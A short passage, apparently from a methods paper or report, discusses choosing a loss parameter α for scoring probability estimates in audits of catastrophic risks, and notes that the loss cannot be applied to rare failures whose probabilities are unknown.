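For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate of half the true value. A method that always reported a probability near one would then do better than a method whose estimates were consistently a third of the true value. A tester who uses such a setting should also report the results at α = 1.5, which heavily penalizes extreme overestimates.

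The loss requires known probabilities, so testers can't apply it to the failure that prompted the test. It can help them choose between scores on a more common version of that failure, but a score that does well there may still miss the route that matters most when the failure is rare.
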